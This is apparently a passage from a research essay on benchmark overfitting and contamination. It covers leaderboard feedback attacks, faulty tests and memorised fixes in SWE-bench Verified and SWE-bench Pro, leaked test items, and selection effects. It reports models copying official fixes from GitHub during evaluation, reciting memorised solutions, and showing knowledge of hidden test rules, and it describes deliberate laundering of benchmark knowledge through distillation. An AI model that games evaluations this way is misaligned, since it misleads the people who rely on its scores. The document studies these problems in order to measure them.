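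The researchers compared two kinds of limited feedback. In one, the leaderboard published a score only when a submission set a new overall record. In the other, it published a submission's task-level profile only if the profile was undominated, meaning that no earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and the researchers repeated it on 250 random splits into reused and held-out items.

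A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out items. Each of the 250 splits has a largest difference between the best published result and the best result on held-out items, and the score gap in the table is the 90th percentile of these 250 differences.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, overall records | False winners, undominated profiles | Gap, overall records | Gap, undominated profiles |
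|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Average | | | 48.5% | 95.2% | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |

None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every first place was false.

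The difference was clearest on HELM Lite, where a leaderboard that reported only overall records almost never revealed anything about a random router, but one that reported undominated task-level profiles revealed an average of 12,964 routers, about 40% of those submitted. On the other three benchmarks, about two routers set overall records, while between 529 and 1,787 had undominated profiles.

The gaps in the table include ordinary sampling noise, because the reused and held-out items are different. On HELM Lite, the 2.0-point gap under overall records must be mostly noise, since the attacker learned almost nothing. The extra gap from task-level profiles is more informative. It ranged from 2.5 to 8.5 points across the benchmarks, and its 95% interval excluded zero on every one.

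Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, but less so when the leaderboard had several ways to define the best model. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin lowered the false-winner rate to 8.4% for overall records and 66.8% for profiles. Larger margins lowered it further but also began to hide real improvements.

These results show what overfitting is possible with this feedback, but ordinary developers don't submit 32,768 random routers. A false winner may still be a good model. On HELM Capabilities with profile feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones, in a field of 68 real models.

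Still, the experiment makes the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle a weaker reason for confidence in current benchmarks. Those results come from leaderboards with one main score, where a developer who reacts only to clear records gets little feedback. A developer who looks for any task on which a new model leads will see many more records, some of them due to luck. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this misleads people in practice. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task-level comparisons influenced later models, then check the gains on fresh items.

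### Counting the information in task-level scores

Task-level scores also use up the information budget faster. On a 500-item test, an exact total score carries at most 6.2 nats per submission. If the test is split into five 100-item tasks, the five task scores can carry up to 5·ln 101, or 23.1 nats. The cap on the average gap then passes 100 points at 44 submissions instead of 161.

Publishing only undominated profiles may not help much. If 40 of 100 submissions are undominated, about the same share as in the HELM Lite attack, their profiles can carry more than 900 nats of information. A leaderboard that shows only which submissions set an overall record carries at most 28 nats if there are no more than ten records.

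Many benchmarks publish more than task scores. All four in the experiment had public results for individual items, but the simulated attacker was not allowed to use them as feedback. On a 500-item test, a single submission's list of right and wrong answers can carry up to 347 nats of information, enough to allow an average gap of 59 points.

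## SWE-bench Verified: where the assumptions fail

To bound the mutual information between a test and a model, we have to know every way information about the test items could have reached the model. Researchers can ensure we know this in a controlled experiment with AI agents, but not for SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of language models' programming ability until early 2026. The other assumptions behind the bounds also fail for SWE-bench Verified.

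Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It solves the task if the new code passes both the tests that failed before the human programmers' fix and a set of tests that passed before and after it. The model doesn't see the tests, but the tasks, tests and fixes are all public.

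When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the tasks. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. On 23 February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score, and advised other developers to stop too. Its reason was that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

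The six-point rise amounts to 30 tasks. If the tasks are independent and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But a model can score higher on these tasks without being better at programming.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

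- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One task from the project Pylint asks for support for Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all three.
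- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since models usually pass them.

If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, and the other 418 are sound, a model could score at most 83.6% by skill alone. The record of 80.9% was already close to that.

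### Recalled fixes

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, the web framework used in the task, may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole rise in the record, though this may be a coincidence. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these tasks had also been solved by earlier models, or how many GPT-5.2 solved by a lucky guess or by following the style of the surrounding code.

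To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task and its fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model hadn't been given. One AI judge rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

All three models recalled some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one task when given a fragment of its description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of a fix after seeing only the task's ID. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, so we can't convert these findings into percentage points of benchmark score. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may also have been able to solve the task without having seen it.

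### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

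*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro by changing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. Whenever a task's instructions were rewritten after a confirmed fault, an engineer who hadn't seen the original solved the new version from the text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%).

Unclear instructions had lowered the original scores, and open internet access had inflated them. After 27 repairs to the instructions, all the frontier systems solved 15 tasks that every system had failed before. One frontier model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114, or 15.6 points on 731 tasks. They acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training, so some of the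 99.4% may still come from memory.

Other researchers have cleaned the benchmark differently. *One to More, More to One* (2026), for example, removed 113 tasks and repaired none. Scores reported for "SWE-bench Pro" therefore come from several versions of the benchmark.

Pro scores do not measure inflation on Verified. The best models scored about 75% on Verified around the time 23.3% was a leading score on Pro, but even a model with no inflation would have scored lower on Pro, because Pro's tasks are harder. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a study of how coding agents cope when users edit the code, compared samples of tasks from both benchmarks and found that the official fix changed an average of 13 lines on Verified and 361 on Pro. The gap in scores combines inflation, the difference in difficulty, and faults in both tests. For the same reason, the later rise to 80.3% on Pro does not show that inflation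 on Verified had disappeared.

### Scores are not the only channel

The leaderboard bounds assume that developers learn about the test items only through scores. If this were true of SWE-bench Verified, and developers had fixed all 173 models on its leaderboard in advance, the cap on the winner's average gap would be √(ln 173/1000), or 7.2 points. Even under these generous assumptions, the cap is larger than the six-point rise. It also leaves out private test runs, which anyone can do because the tasks are public. A six-point average gap requires only about 5 bits of information.

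Contamination adds far more information than the scores do. As on GSM8K, the cap reaches 100 points at 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per task. At Arora and Zhang's rate of 1 bit per character, remembering one nine-character name like `edit_only` for each task would take 9 bits and raise the cap to 177 points. The theorem still holds, but the cap is useless because a score can't be overstated by more than 100 points. Conditional mutual information counts at most 1 bit per task, but its cap can still reach 118 points.

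Counting memorised tasks gives a better limit. If a model could have recalled the fixes for 31 of the 500 tasks, recall raised its score by at most 6.2 points, however many bits those fixes contain. The count requires a way to find out which tasks the model has memorised.

### Counting leaked items

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues made such a count for four base models with published weights. They gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered, because base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a test item as leaked if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options, and the correct answer or reference solution, none of which was in the prompt. They then recalculated each model's scores with no credit for leaked items.

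| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with no credit for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 68.6% |

The averages cover 20 benchmarks. ERNIE had the highest average of the four models before the correction and the lowest after it. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, had leaked into all four models to some extent. ERNIE even reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the original problems.

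The corrected scores give no credit for leaked items, even those a model could have solved anyway, so ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The method also misses items that a model has learned but doesn't write out word for word. If a complete match of the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average falls to 60.9%. The 16.6-point drop in ERNIE's average is therefore neither an estimate of inflation nor a strict limit on it.

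The 20 benchmarks did not include SWE-bench Verified, and the results apply to base models from four developers. But the results show that the amount of contamination can differ greatly between models of the same generation.

### Familiar tasks with small changes

A model can also do unusually well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar tasks, even if it hasn't memorised any item. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* that the usual contamination checks mainly look for copies and near-copies of test items, so they miss synthetic training data that targets a benchmark without copying it.

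MaxxBench, published by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in October 2026, tests for this by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. For example, a modified task may require lowercase file names. The reference solutions and tests change to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using four attempts per original task and two per modified task.

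| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

With 89 independent tasks, the standard error of each drop is at most about 7 points, and probably well below that because each modified task is paired with its original. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drops.

Greater difficulty is a more likely explanation. An unusual requirement gives even a model that has never seen the original task one more thing to get wrong. The GSM1k paper timed people on the old and new problems to check that the two sets were equally hard, but Qin and colleagues report no similar check for the modified tasks. They also tested no model known not to have trained on DeepSWE or anything like it. The drops are consistent with overfitting, but part of them may have other causes.

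DeepSWE was supposed to resist contamination. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, its 113 tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions never became part of the public projects. If the drops reflect overfitting, keeping the solutions out of public code did not prevent it.

Qin and colleagues also looked for knowledge of hidden tests in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Following an earlier report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, they checked whether a model's reasoning contained rules that were in the tests but not in the task's instructions. An AI judge found such rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro for the instructions to a task about harmonising a chorale, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A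 model could guess some such rules, since textbooks also give vocal ranges, but guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between the two versions.

### Five hundred tasks from twelve projects

The 500 tasks are not independent either. A model that handles Django's code well will tend to do well on all the Django tasks. In *SWE-Touch*, a random sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified contained 101 from Django, 31 from SymPy, 15 from the documentation tool Sphinx, 14 from the astronomy library Astropy, and 39 from six other projects. The hardest tasks are just as concentrated. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 22 of the 45 tasks that should take a programmer at least an hour come from Django.

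The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score. If n items fall into equal clusters of m, and the results on any two items in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, it is

n/(1 + (m−1)ρ).

With 12 equal clusters, m would be about 42. Because the clusters are unequal, we replace m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is the average size of the cluster an item belongs to. In the sample of 200, this is 11,882/200, or about 59. For 500 tasks in the same proportions, it is about 149, mostly because of Django. We don't know ρ, so the table shows results for several assumed values.

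| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Cap for the best of 100 fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 0.01 | 202 | 2.8 points | 11 points |
| 0.05 | 60 | 5.2 points | 20 points |
| 0.10 | 32 | 7.1 points | 27 points |

The caps assume the scores are roughly normal. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in a plot of the results, cuts the effective sample size by more than half. The effective sample size can't fall below about 3.4, however high ρ is, so at worst the benchmark is as informative as a test of three or four unrelated projects.

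We need this correction if we want to know how well a model fixes bugs in Python projects in general, because the benchmark samples only 12 projects, and one of them counts for half the score. If we only want to know how well it fixes bugs in these 12 projects, in these proportions, the differences between projects add no sampling error, because the benchmark is meant to average over them.

Clustering by project affects the gain from one model to the next less than it affects either model's score, because a project that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. But a new model's lead can be concentrated in one project. A model that improved by 12 points on Django tasks and not at all on the others would gain 6 points overall, as much as the record rose.

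### What the tasks are a sample of

The bounds also assume that the items are drawn at random from a population, and it is hard to say what that population is for SWE-bench Verified.

The original SWE-bench pairs bug reports with the code changes that resolved them. According to Epoch AI, it includes only changes that the project had accepted and that added or modified tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the next steps.

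1. OpenAI took 1,699 tasks at random from the original benchmark.
2. Three software developers reviewed each one, and OpenAI removed it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539.
3. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random from the rest.

The final benchmark contains 500 of the about 539 tasks that passed the review. Keeping the hardest tasks hardly distorts it, because more than nine in ten of the others were kept too. But only about 39 tasks from the original population are left outside the benchmark, so the population of interest has to be something larger, such as future bugs in the same projects or programming work in general, and the 500 tasks are not a random draw from either.

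With some choices of population, the mutual-information bound does not reflect contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the whole history of Django up to 2024, and we take the population to be all the bugs fixed in that history. The model would do equally well on any other sample of those bugs, so its score is not inflated as an estimate for that population. Its mutual information with the 500 chosen tasks is also zero, since it would have been the same model if OpenAI had chosen 500 others. The bound is small and correct, but it doesn't cover next year's bugs, on which the model may do much worse.

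Faulty tests cause a similar problem. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, population accuracy is the share of tasks on which a model would both fix the bug and use the right names. New tasks collected the same way would have the same fault, so testing on them would not reveal it. OpenAI found evidence that models that have seen the tasks in training are more likely to pass these tests, because they know the missing details. A model that relies on skill can therefore fail tests that a model relying on memory passes.

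### One test set and one history

Mutual information describes how the final model would vary if the test set had been different. To measure it, we would have to repeat two years of work by every developer many times, each time starting with a different set of 500 tasks chosen by OpenAI in 2024, and compare the resulting models with the real ones. Unlike Bertran and colleagues, who could restart their agents, we can't repeat the work of a whole industry.

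Counting the possible records of a leaderboard's feedback avoided this problem in the earlier cases. SWE-bench Verified has no complete record of the feedback, because developers can run the tests privately as often as they like.

Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert doesn't help either, because the bit count excludes the training data the expert receives. A language model's training data may contain the fixes themselves, in which case the count would miss that information about the test.

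Even if we knew the mutual information exactly, it would bound only the average gap over the test sets that OpenAI might have chosen, so the gap on the actual test set could be larger.

### What developers learn from one another

The limit on each developer's inflation depends on whether developers learn from each other's results. Suppose ten developers each receive ten exact scores on 500 independent tasks. If they work in isolation, each developer's model carries at most 62 nats of information about the test, and its average inflation is at most 25 points. If they learn from each other's results, any of the models could carry up to 622 nats, and the limit rises to 79 points.

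Real developers are far from isolated, since they read the same papers, train on much of the same web text, and often train on the outputs of other companies' models. This last practice, called distillation, can accidentally transfer knowledge of test items to a model whose developer never looked at them. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2025) showed that someone could also use distillation deliberately to pass benchmark-specific knowledge through training steps that look legitimate.

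The chain rule still applies to the total information, so a bound for the whole field would hold if somebody could count all that information. But a developer can't show that its own model's score isn't inflated by limiting its own use of the test.

The contributions of a model and its scaffold are also hard to separate. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and its builders can tune it on the benchmark too. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds each on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by less than a point, but Inkling's scores ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%, a larger difference than the six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified. Independent testing doesn't necessarily remove this effect from a trend, since evaluators also change their scaffolds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to the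 institute's scaffold in February 2026.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

The choice of test items can also depend on the models. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 notes that benchmark builders are often advised to make scores as low as possible at launch. An easy way to do this is to keep only the items that current models get wrong.

Building a benchmark from questions that a current model gets wrong can make later progress look larger than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any candidate question correctly. The builders give it four attempts at each question and keep the 34% of questions that it gets wrong at least once. On those questions, the model was right in 71% of the attempts used for selection, but it would be right in 90% of new attempts. If the builders report the 71% and then test a new model of exactly the same quality,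 the new model will seem 19 points better. This is regression to the mean, because the builders selected questions on which the first model had been unlucky.

Retesting the old model removes this effect, but not the effect of its lasting weaknesses. Suppose two models can each solve 80% of all questions, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If the builders keep only questions that the first model can never solve, it will score 0% and the second will score 80%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the difference would be smaller, but the new model would still have an advantage that comes from the selection rather than from greater ability.

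*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this type. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

1. They wrote original prompts and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
2. They wrote variations of each prompt and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong.
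3. Four people tried each original prompt. The researchers removed it, along with its variations, if fewer than three of them solved it.
4. After a quality check, they reduced each family to one original and three variations, usually by dropping the variation that models found easiest.

This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to find unreliable behaviour. The five best models in the published results get 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. None of the seven models used for the selection is among the 18 in those results, and every score comes from new attempts, so regression to the mean doesn't affect the scores. But it would be a mistake to treat the whole difference between these scores and the earlier seven models' failures as progress.

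The same effect works in the opposite direction for people. Kelly and colleagues report that the human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original prompts in the final benchmark, compared with 80.3% on all 315 candidates. Some of this increase comes from removing ambiguous prompts. But the 90.8% includes the same answers the researchers used to decide which prompts to keep, so new testers would probably do slightly worse.

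SWE-Bench Pro V2 also has a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, selected because at least two of five model families had failed them. The mutual-information bounds don't cover this kind of selection, because the selected tasks are no longer a random draw from the original pool. Even a model that has never influenced the test or been influenced by it can score differently on them than on the original pool.

### Hidden and replaced items

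An obvious reply is that organisers could keep the items secret or regularly replace them. Each of these restores some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Secret items, used repeatedly | New items, used once |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are the only channel | Restored if nothing leaks | No longer needed |
| Items are independent | Not restored | Not restored |
| Items are a random draw from a defined population | Not restored | Not restored |
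| The information can be known | An upper limit only | Restored, because it is zero |
| Developers' contributions can be separated | Not restored | No longer needed |

SWE-bench Verified always hid its tests from models while they worked, but the tests weren't secret because anyone could download them. Kelly and colleagues publish only 112 of their 544 prompts. Even so, testing a company's model usually means sending the prompts to that company's servers, so the organisers have to trust the company not to keep them.

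Adaptive reuse is also possible when prompts are secret. The exact number of correct answers on 432 private prompts reveals up to 6.1 nats of information. If the prompts were independent, one such result would allow an average gap of up to 8.4 points in the next model's score. But the prompts come in families of four similar ones, and if a model always got all four right or all four wrong, the limit would be 17 points.

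New items solve these problems completely for models finished before the items were written. Such a model can't contain information about which items the organisers would write, whatever its developers trained on or learned from each other. After the first round of results, information about the new items can begin to reach later models, as it can with any other items.

Neither approach makes the items independent or representative, or repairs a faulty test. SWE-bench Pro used new tasks from different projects, and about 30% of them were still broken. Checking tasks is also slow. For the second version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems reported in 200 tasks.

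Replacing the tasks also makes it difficult to measure progress, because one edition may be harder than the next. Organisers can avoid this by running the old and new leaders on the same new tasks, provided they didn't choose those tasks based on either model's failures. If 15% of the tasks are solved by exactly one of the two models, a six-point gain needs about 160 independent tasks to be two standard errors above zero. A gain of 0.8 points, the typical size of a new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, would need about 9,400.
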